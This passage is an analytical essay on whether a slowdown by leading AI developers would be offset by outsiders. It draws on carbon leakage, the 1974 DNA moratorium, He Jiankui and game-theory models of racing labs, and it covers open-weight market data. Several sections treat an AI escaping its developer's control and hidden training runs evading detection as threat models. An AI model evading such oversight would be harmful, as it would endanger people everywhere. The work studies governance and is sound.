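When some countries tax or cap carbon emissions, emissions may rise in countries that do not. Economists call this carbon leakage and estimate its rate. Unlike a cartel, the countries that limit emissions do so to prevent harm, so these estimates help test whether the motive for restraint much affects how outsiders respond.

Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, pooled 310 estimates of leakage from 25 studies, mostly computer simulations. Leakage is the share of emissions cuts in countries with a climate policy that is offset by increases in countries outside it. Without border measures, leakage typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. With a charge on the carbon in imports, the mean fell to 6%.

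Leakage happens in two main ways. A steel plant that pays for its emissions may lose customers to one that doesn't. Restrained countries also burn less fuel, which lowers its world price and leads other countries to burn more. Estimates of the first effect depend on how easily buyers switch to foreign steel or cement. Estimates of the second depend on how sharply fuel producers cut output when the price falls. If they keep pumping, the price drops further and outsiders use more. Leakage is also smaller when more countries restrain themselves, since fewer outsiders remain.

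Some assumptions produce far worse results. *Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage* (Babiker, 2005) let energy-intensive industries relocate and gave larger plants a cost advantage. In one version leakage reached 130%, so the policy raised world emissions. Leakage can exceed 100% only if the production that moves is dirtier in its new location or grows after it gets there.

Studies of actual policies have found less dramatic effects. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence that the European carbon market had moved emissions abroad through trade. But the carbon price was low for much of the period they studied, and factories received many free permits, so the finding is weak evidence about the effects of a stricter policy. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, did find an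 effect. Countries that had accepted limits under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, imported about 8% more embodied carbon (the carbon emitted in making the imported goods) from countries that had not.

Outsiders in these studies still take the extra business, even though climate change harms every country. A country that builds a new steel plant gets all of the profit but suffers only a small part of the damage from the plant's emissions.

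### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, covered experiments that would make bacteria resistant to more antibiotics or able to produce new toxins, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. The scientists feared that such bacteria might escape and spread.

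The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. Berg later wrote that researchers everywhere had observed the moratorium.

A laboratory with the right equipment could have broken the pause cheaply and within weeks. But few laboratories had the skills, and most of those relied on public funds and on one another. Many of them wanted Stanley Cohen's plasmid (a small ring of DNA used to carry genes into bacteria), which he sent out on condition that recipients avoid certain risky experiments. The scientists would also have been the first exposed to anything that escaped. And they gave up little, since the pause was short and covered only part of their field.

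The record looks less perfect if it includes secret work. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes how Soviet leaders decided in the early 1970s to apply the new genetics to weapons. The government was building a hidden network of laboratories to do this while Soviet scientists attended Asilomar. The decision came before the moratorium, so the scientists' restraint didn't cause it. An appeal among scientists couldn't have stopped it either.

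The rules that followed the pause shifted some work to another country and some to a different method. American guidelines of 1976 required very secure laboratories for cloning human genes. In *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), Stephen Hall tells how a Harvard team trying to make human insulin took its experiment to a British military laboratory that met the standard. The new company Genentech and its partners instead built the insulin gene from chemicals, an arguably safer method that the guidelines didn't cover, and succeeded first.

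### He Jiankui and heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. The Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted an international summit in December 2015, where the organizers said it would be irresponsible to attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the risks were better understood and society broadly agreed to it.

Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed in 2019. The project took a small team a little over two years. He had trained in the United States and used a published editing method, so he relied heavily on the knowledge of scientists who were themselves holding back. The medical risk fell on the children, but he also risked his career and freedom. A Chinese court sentenced him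 to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan.

Restraint may even have made the experiment more attractive to him, because anyone willing to ignore the norm could still be the first to do it. Outsiders benefit from a cartel's restraint in a similar way, though they gain from high prices rather than prestige.

One laboratory's defection did not lead many others to follow. Scientists condemned the experiment, and China made such work a crime. Baylis and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable genome editing and that none expressly allowed it. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced plans to edit embryos, but he did not get approval to start a pregnancy. The norm has mostly kept the practice rare, but it did not stop one laboratory from going ahead.

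### Which features AI development shares

The entries below describe the outsiders in each case. For a cartel, the harm that members try to avoid is a low price.

| Case | Speed of expansion | Cost to outsiders | Need for members' knowledge | Share in the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC, 1973–86 | Slow for three years, then large | High, for remote fields | Little | Yes |
| OPEC and shale | Fast once drilling was under way | High per barrel | Little | Yes |
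| Vitamin B6 | 3% to 48% of the market in two years | Low enough to undercut the cartel | Little | Yes |
| Shipping | Fast with ships available | Months of ruinous rates | Little | Yes |
| Carbon limits | Fast for fuel use, slow for new plants | Low, since fuel gets cheaper | Little | Yes, but each bears a small part |
| Recombinant DNA | Weeks for an equipped laboratory | Little money, but risk to funding and standing | High | Yes |
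| Genome editing | A little over two years | Modest money, then prison | High | Hardly |

Building the data centers for a frontier model, like developing an oil field, takes years and a great deal of money. A developer that already has the chips can respond much sooner, as a shale driller can. The difference matters because the slowdowns proposed in 2026 are short. Amodei spoke of an extra year or two for safety work. After two years, oil producers outside OPEC had barely begun to respond, while Chinese makers of vitamin B6 had taken almost half the market.

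AI looks more like the two biological cases than like oil or vitamins, because followers in AI learn partly from the leaders, who can therefore withhold something outsiders want. But the scientists of 1974 could also count on public funders to back them up. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, and they have less reason to object if a developer outside an agreement carries on.

An AI system that escaped its developer's control could harm people anywhere, including in the country that built it. That gives outsiders a stake in safety that He Jiankui lacked. But carbon leakage suggests that this stake may not be enough to restrain them, because a developer may expect to keep most of the profit from a powerful model while the whole world shares the risk. Some developers may also doubt that the risk exists, whereas oil producers could not doubt that a price was falling.

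Detection may be the hardest part of an AI slowdown. OPEC's members could see tankers leaving port, and vitamin buyers knew at once when a cheaper supplier appeared. A training run can stay hidden for months, as the Soviet laboratories did for years. Carbon limits still achieve most of their intended cut if increases elsewhere offset 14% of it, but one hidden project could be enough to defeat a slowdown meant for safety.

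These cases are too few and too different to show how likely restraint in AI would be to fail. Historians and economists also tend to study the cartels and moratoria that left good records or ended dramatically.

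## Whether rivals speed up or slow down when a leader slows

The cartel models deal with output and prices, but the second premise, that outsiders will not slow down when the leaders do, is about speed. Economists have recently built models in which AI developers choose how fast to advance.

When a leader slows down, first place becomes easier for a rival to win. The rival may push harder as a result, or it may relax because it can now win without hurrying. If a powerful AI system could cause a disaster that ruins every developer, each of them also has a selfish reason to wait. Oil producers outside OPEC faced no comparable risk when they pumped more.

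### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

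A disaster can happen only once the more capable firm passes the threshold. From then on, the chance of disaster per unit of time (the hazard) depends on how far above the threshold that firm is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β, so both earn more if they advance together.

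An equilibrium is a pair of plans where neither firm can gain by changing only its own plan. Which equilibria exist depends on the effective hazard, a single number that measures how dangerous it is to start racing from the threshold.

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

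The lower cutoff compares both firms racing with both firms pacing, which means keeping level with the safety threshold. Racing firms advance faster than the threshold by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster than those of pacing firms by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than that difference, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together.

The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone, given that its rival advances either way. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so a race by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

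If safety advances half as fast as a racing firm (g = 0.5), α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9, with the leader on the threshold and its rival a little behind. If the leader expects the rival to catch up and then pace, it slows down at once and both stay safe. If it expects the rival to race forever, it races, because slowing until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 per unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing.

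In this middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. An agreement could help by giving each firm a reason to expect the other to stop. Faster safety progress, a greater hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

### Why the follower races even when pacing holds

In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, possibly zero, and stops there until either the threshold or its rival catches up. If the threshold catches up first, the leader advances with it while the follower closes the gap. If the follower catches up first, both firms pause until the threshold reaches them. After that, they advance together at the same speed as the threshold.

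The follower's rush adds no danger in this model, because only the most capable firm's position affects the hazard. It even encourages the leader to wait, because a faster follower catches up sooner. Outsiders can therefore refuse to slow down, as the second premise says, without defeating the leader's restraint. If a Chinese laboratory kept racing after American developers slowed down, observers could not tell from that alone whether it would also race past them, and they would find out only once it had caught up.

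If safety is far behind, however, the leader races forever. Systems already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, so waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued exposure to that danger. In this model, firms therefore have more reason to start pacing before capability gets far ahead of safety.

Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms cannot see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a fixed lag L between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough, and the maximum lag grows with the danger. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, the maximum is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

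Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on internal models, though an outsider may not admit them.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) presents a different model, in which danger does not restrain anyone. Two players in a winner-takes-all race decide when to deploy an AI system that could ruin them both. Each expects the other to deploy if it waits. Ruin would be equally bad for a player whether it went first or second, so it cancels out when the player compares deploying with waiting, and a worse disaster gives neither player more reason to wait.

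Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh mainly about what a rival does when a leader waits. Tan treats the race as already under way and assumes the rival speeds up by default. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the rival stops when it catches up, so waiting can prevent the disaster. Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, which makes second place much worse than it is for the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

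### What a month of delay must be worth to a lab

Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows for more and quantifies the result. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. In Gan's main case, slower labs face less danger because they have more time to learn about safety. A disaster at any lab destroys the future value of all of them.

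A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the hazard by enough. Gan calls the necessary reduction the hurdle. For labs that race, it is

N r + κ(N − 1)π

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which measures what a lab loses by receiving its payoff a month later.
- κ measures how much a head start matters. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ.
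- π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. If the prize is Π and each lab is worth B without it, π = Π/(Π + NB).

A lab that slows down alone loses r to the delay and κ(N − 1)π/N through worse odds of winning. Because it accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, it reduces the total by only 1/N as much as if every lab slowed down. The month must therefore be worth N times the lab's private loss, which gives the formula. Under a rule that binds every lab, no lab's odds change, so the month need only be worth r.

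With three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. This gives a hurdle of 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Most of the three-lab hurdle comes from the contest for the prize. In the next table, the prize stays at three times B and the number of labs varies.

| Labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of disaster |
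|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number, common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Each additional lab gives the others one more rival to beat and makes each responsible for a smaller share of the danger. An outsider that reached the frontier would therefore make the existing labs less willing to wait, and it would also do frontier research of its own.

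This result partly reflects an assumption that, at a given research share, the industry's total hazard is the same for any number of labs. When Gan instead gives each lab a fixed hazard, the labs may do less research as their number grows. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculated, which cover one to five labs.

The 95% figure for four labs reflects how much the model omits. It means the labs serve no customers, which they can afford only because the model leaves out their income during the period.

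An agreement that covers safety but not speed, such as the White House Accord, leaves the hurdle unchanged. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, three racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of disaster would fall from 75% to about 54%, while a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4%.

### How rivals respond to one lab's restraint

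When one lab slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize. Its speed depends on how much it would gain from a further month of lead. A rival with better odds has more to lose in a disaster, which makes it more cautious. But if its odds were well below even, they also become more sensitive to a head start, which gives it a reason to push harder. Gan shows that when the labs start out level and one slows down slightly, the others slow down too if

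Π/B > N(N − 2)

With two labs, the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times B, and with four, only if it is worth more than eight times B. If the prize is smaller than that, the rivals speed up.

Gan's main case has three labs and a prize of exactly three times B, so the rivals do not respond to a slight slowdown, though they do respond to a large one. The table shows what happens when one lab cuts its research share from 50%.

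| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of disaster | Chance if all adopted the same share | Part of that gain one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down in every row, whereas the outsiders in the Cournot example replaced two thirds of what the members gave up. If the rivals in the first row had stayed at 50%, the chance of disaster under Gan's hazard formula would be about 61%. Their slowing down lowers it by roughly another four points. Measured in hazard, the leakage rate is about minus one quarter, meaning that for every unit of hazard the restrained lab removes, its rivals remove another quarter of a unit.

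One lab that slows down alone still achieves little, because most of the danger comes from the other two. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last either. Once every lab had slowed to the common pace, each would gain by speeding up again, much as a cartel member gains by selling more than its quota.

### If every lab published its findings

Gan finds that labs could end the race without a rule on speed if they all published their capability findings as soon as they made them. They would then work from one shared frontier, and no lab could improve its odds of winning the prize by working faster. Each lab's research would also advance every lab by the same amount, so the lab would face all the danger it added. The hurdle would fall from 8.3% a month to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule. If the labs kept their findings secret but speed no longer affected who won the prize, the hurdle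 would fall only to 0.75%.

Actual releases do not work this way. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, and research it never publishes gives it a private reason to speed up. An open-weight release provides a finished model but not necessarily the methods used to build it. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan's model leaves out. An outsider that used these findings without publishing its own would have both, and could pull ahead of every lab that published.

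### What an outsider indifferent to the danger would change

Gan's numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% chance of disaster come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would settle on a research share of 50%. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the racing hurdle is seven times the common one instead of 33 times. If the full-speed period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the 50% share.

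Both main papers are preprints from autumn 2026, so other economists have had little time to check them. Gan reports using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra. The labs in Gan's model are identical and never change their research share, so they cannot react when a rival pulls ahead. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react, but they also have equal abilities. Neither model lets followers learn from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models that separately.

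The two main models also assume that every firm fears the disaster, since it would end the firm's own profits. A real outsider might doubt that the danger exists, or a government might fear defeat by a rival more than the disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states and find conditions under which the leader pauses and the follower does not, an outcome they call "Subversion". The leader fears a disaster and expects to win anyway. The follower sees a small chance of overtaking and considers losing control of AI a small enough harm to take that chance.

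A firm can keep racing just because it suspects that its rival is indifferent to disaster. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can never restart once they stop, where each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops. If they trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With somewhat more trust, both an immediate stop and an endless race are possible. With high trust, two firms that both fear disaster are unlikely to race forever.

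Firms need less trust in each other when the technology is more dangerous. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the hazard is ten times the discount rate, and a firm takes two units of time on average to learn that its rival has stopped. The formulas imply that endless racing ceases to be an equilibrium once a firm thinks it about 17% likely that its rival would ever stop. Racing is so dangerous in this example that even a small chance of a response makes stopping worthwhile. Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, but it can also make agreement harder, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

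If the incumbents know that an outsider will never stop and can reach the frontier, the damage depends on whether every lab adds to the danger or only the most capable system matters. In Gan's model, each of the three labs adds a danger of its own, so restraint by two of them still helps when the third races. If two keep to the common pace while the third devotes 95% of its computing power to research, the hazard formula gives about a 45% chance of disaster, compared with 6% if all three held back and 75% if they all raced. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable system matters, so the incumbents' restraint would delay the danger until the outsider passed the safety threshold, but could not reduce it once the outsider was in front.

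## Open-weight developers and newcomers: entry under the incumbents' prices

In the models of rivalry in speed, every developer can already compete at the frontier, but most outsiders would first need a great deal of money to get there. In cartel theory that money comes from customers, because the members' restraint raises the price outsiders can charge. If the leading AI developers slowed down, the commercial outsiders most likely to gain would be the companies, most of them Chinese, that publish their models' weights, and the newcomers whose backers can spend billions before many customers arrive.

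### How open weights push prices down

A company that keeps its weights secret decides who may sell its model and at what price. Once a developer publishes the weights, any cloud company with suitable chips can run the model and sell access to it. These hosts did not pay for the training, so competition pushes the price toward the cost of running the model. According to the Hindustan Times, DeepSeek charged $0.28 in July for a million tokens from its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* reports that by late November more than 40 companies were selling the newer V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models.

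A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies others have downloaded, even if it keeps its next model's weights private. If DeepSeek joined an agreement to slow down, the 40 hosts could still sell V4.1 Flash. Access to a model with unpublished weights, by contrast, can end overnight. In June the US government tried to reserve Anthropic's Fable 5 for American citizens, and for three weeks nobody could use it.

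Open weights therefore cap the price of any work that open models do well. Incumbents that slowed down could not charge more for summarizing documents or routine coding, because dozens of hosts would offer the same work at close to cost. High prices could make room for newcomers only in the harder work that open models can't yet do.

### Many tokens, less money

Open-weight models account for a large and growing share of AI use but a much smaller share of revenue. The clearest figures come from Vercel, whose AI Gateway connects business software to models from many developers.

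| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | over 71% | about 23% |

The figures up to July come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figures come from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and the September figures come from Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. According to the September figures, the average open-weight token cost about an eighth as much as a closed one.

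OpenRouter shows the same gap between use and spending. The tracking site Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) estimated in April that Anthropic had 12.3% of tokens and 46.3% of spending, while DeepSeek had 6.3% of tokens and 0.9% of spending. Chinese models have since moved ahead in use. Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reported that they took 48% of requests in one week of October, against 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that six Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. But The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* found that Chinese models led in spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task.

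Neither service represents the whole market, because both attract customers who like to compare models, and large companies often buy directly from the developer. Vercel values tokens at list prices and counts only four open-weight developers.

Much of the outsiders' growth is also new business. Between May and June, use of American models on OpenRouter rose by two thirds while use of Chinese models tripled. A token that nobody would have bought at Anthropic's price does not displace an Anthropic sale, so these shares are weak evidence of the leakage rate.

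### What the incumbents charge

Prices rise steeply with capability. Artificial Analysis, a research firm, measures what models cost to complete each task in its tests. The Hindustan Times reports that the average in July was $0.04 for DeepSeek's best model, $2.75 for Fable and $0.95 for Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released that month. K3 came close to Fable in ability at about a third of the cost, but it cost 24 times as much as DeepSeek's model.

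Competition from cheaper rivals has already affected the incumbents' prices. At the end of July OpenAI announced price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, two of its cheaper models. The Business Times reports that Anthropic then dropped a planned price rise for Sonnet 5, its mid-range model. Neither company cut the price of its best model in this round. In September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at twice the price per token of GPT-5.6 Sol, and within two days Astra accounted for a third of Vercel customers' spending on OpenAI.

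Customers thus pay a premium for the best model and very little for the rest. Vercel describes Anthropic's premium as the gap between what cheap models can do and what its customers need done. If Anthropic stopped improving its models while Moonshot continued, that gap would shrink, and Anthropic's prices would probably fall. Outsiders would take customers because the leaders' advantage had shrunk, rather than under the price umbrella of cartel theory, in which restraint raises the members' prices and lets outsiders undercut them.

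### When Fable 5 disappeared

The suspension of Fable 5 in June is the closest thing so far to a test of what customers do when a leading model is unavailable. If many had switched to open-weight models, those models' revenue should have risen that month. They gained tokens, as they had since April, but their share of spending on Vercel's gateway stayed under 4%. That share more than doubled in July, after Fable 5 had returned, and almost all of the increase went to K3 and to GLM-5.2, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, had released in June. The release of better open-weight models seems to have shifted more spending than the suspension did.

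Anthropic kept more than 60% of spending on the gateway throughout, so most of the money probably stayed with its other models. When Fable 5 came back, its daily use returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. According to the Hindustan Times, the suspension also led many companies to try open-weight models so they would depend less on a single developer.

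Three weeks is a short time, and customers could expect the model to come back. A year without new models would be a harder test. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* reports that three quarters of the teams using a model on the gateway move to another in the month after its use peaks. Of the teams that switch, four in five choose a newer model and six in ten choose a different developer. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) puts the peak within four weeks of launch. If the incumbents released nothing for a year, these customers would find newer models only among outsiders.

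But they might not leave for a worse one. In August, nine in ten teams that used Fable 5 cut back on it, and more of them went to Anthropic's Opus 5, at about half the price per token, than to any other model. Anthropic has since lost share even without a slowdown. Clubic reports that its share of spending on the gateway has halved since December to about 32%, while OpenAI's has risen from about 9% to 15%. Anthropic still had 64% in August, so most of the fall must have come in the autumn, when it was releasing new models every few weeks. Vercel sometimes revises its methods, so the 64% and 32% figures may not be fully comparable.

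### Whether sales below the frontier pay for reaching it

Outsiders' sales of today's models move frontier work to them only if the income pays for more capable models, so how much these market shares matter depends on the cost of frontier training.

In October, Chinese regulators proposed 10^26 training calculations as one test of an advanced model. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, so a run of that size would take roughly 69 million chip-hours, or about a month on 100,000 chips. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost about $140 million. Buying them at around $30,000 each would cost $3 billion, excluding buildings, networks and electricity.

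Frontier models had passed that scale by 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent about $490 million on training Grok 4, released that July. Final training runs are only a small part of the cost, because developers run many experiments first. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion worth of computing power for research and training in 2024.

The open-weight companies earn far less than the incumbents. In August, annualized revenue (roughly, current monthly sales times twelve) passed $1 billion at Moonshot and reached $1.6 billion at Z.ai and $0.8 billion at MiniMax, a third Chinese company, according to NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026). The same report gives $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, so the three Chinese companies together had about 3% as much revenue as the two American ones. If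 Moonshot had no other costs, its sales would pay for two training runs like Grok 4's, but not for the research behind them.

Suppose a slowdown moved a tenth of Anthropic's and OpenAI's business, $10.5 billion a year, to the Chinese developers. At K3's price relative to Fable's, the same work would bring in about $3.6 billion, roughly doubling their revenue. Open weights help outsiders win customers quickly, but if other cloud companies hosted the models and passed on 30% of their sales, the share Moonshot is reportedly seeking from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the developers would receive only $1.1 billion.

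Moonshot has tried to keep more of the revenue from hosting its models. K3's license requires any company that hosts the model commercially to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once the host's revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Z.ai and Moonshot also charge more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek, and they were the first open-weight developers to attract significant spending on Vercel's gateway.

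For now, investors pay for most of the growth. Moonshot sought $1 billion to $2 billion in the summer and raised $3.5 billion (*China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*, 2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). That round alone brought in more than three times the company's annualized revenue in August. *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) points out that open-weight AI was losing money at the time. By autumn investors valued Moonshot at about $50 billion, and The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* reports that the company may raise up to $5 billion more by selling shares to the public.

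Investors offered more because K3 had come close to the leaders. A slowdown would let every follower get closer to the leaders without extra effort, so it might attract capital to outsiders long before it brought them many customers. The dominant-firm model does not capture this effect because it does not include investors.

Some open-weight developers don't need to make money from their models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that Nvidia publishes models because it expects them to increase demand for its chips. Alibaba, another such developer, sells cloud computing. The price of AI has little influence on how much these companies spend on training, and a slowdown by the incumbents might not change that spending either.

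### Whether open developers will keep publishing

During 2025, competition pushed developers toward openness. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, which summarizes a Stanford analysis, describes Chinese companies adopting licenses with almost no restrictions. Baidu, whose chief executive had argued for closed models, released open-weight models that June. OpenAI followed in August with its first open-weight language models in almost six years.

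In 2026 the Chinese government began moving to restrict overseas access to the country's most advanced AI models. In July officials discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Moonshot nevertheless published K3's weights on 27 July. On 16 October the government released draft export rules, which it is expected to adopt by the end of the year, according to The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*. Under the draft, sending a model's weights abroad could require approval if the model took at least 10^26 calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on certain measures.

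K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a successor of the same size would meet the test. The draft doesn't say which rankings count, and smaller models could also fall under the rankings rule. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites and cloud services (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can cut off the supply but isn't doing so now.

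If Beijing does restrict publication, Chinese developers would keep more of the revenue from each foreign customer, since no other host could undercut them. They would also have to supply all the chips needed to serve those customers. Outsiders in other countries would lose their best free starting point for new models, though they would keep everything already published.

### How quickly newcomers have reached the frontier

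New companies have reached the frontier several times, usually after two to four years and with billions of dollars.

| Developer | Founded | First model at or close to the frontier | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | About three years |
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | Two years and four months |
| Moonshot | Early 2023 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About three and a half years |

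Anthropic and Moonshot both started with people who already knew how the leaders worked. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which is now an incumbent, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had worked at Meta and Google.

xAI was the fastest. Elon Musk registered the company in March 2023, the same month in which he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory stopped, so xAI's rise is not a case of restraint creating an outsider. It does show that a developer's support for a pause is a poor guide to what the developer will do. The company raised $12 billion from investors in 2024 and, by its own account, built a data center with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days. When Grok 4 came out, Artificial Analysis ranked it first.

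xAI did all this without winning many of the customers that newcomers compete for in the cartel model. In April 2026 it had 1% of the tokens on OpenRouter and 0.3% of the spending, according to Codesota. These figures leave out xAI's own chatbot and other direct sales, but they suggest that a newcomer can reach the frontier on its owner's money while the incumbents keep most of the market.

Other well-funded newcomers have moved more slowly. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 and raised about $2 billion that summer. Its first model, Inkling, came out in July 2026 with open weights, and Axios describes it as built for customization. The investor Tunguz (2026) puts it at 975 billion parameters, about a third of K3's size. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion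 in April 2025, before it had released a product. Mistral, a French company founded by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, had the only non-Chinese model among the 25 best open models in the Stanford analysis, but its share of OpenRouter's tokens in April rounded to zero.

Some newcomers gave up. Inflection, which a founder of DeepMind helped to start, raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and within a year Microsoft had hired most of its staff. In 2024 Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, who had left Google to start it. A table of successful entrants therefore makes entry look easier than it is.

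The past may also be a poor guide to entry during a slowdown. In all these cases, the incumbents kept improving their models while newcomers tried to catch up. If the incumbents stopped, a newcomer that would otherwise need three years to catch up might need less. But each new generation of models has cost more to train than the last, so a newcomer starting today faces much higher costs than xAI did in 2023.

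### Staff, chips and money during a slowdown

Researchers could change employers quickly. Most of the American incumbents' researchers work in California, where most noncompete agreements are unenforceable. When Meta rebuilt its AI laboratory in 2025, it reportedly offered some of them packages worth more than $100 million. Unvested shares give many researchers a reason to stay, but that reason would weaken if a slowdown made the shares less valuable.

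People also care about what they work on, so few who signed the July letter on pacing would be likely to leave for a company that intended to race. Employees who found a slowdown frustrating or needless would leave first. Outsiders might then gain capable researchers who worry less than average about safety.

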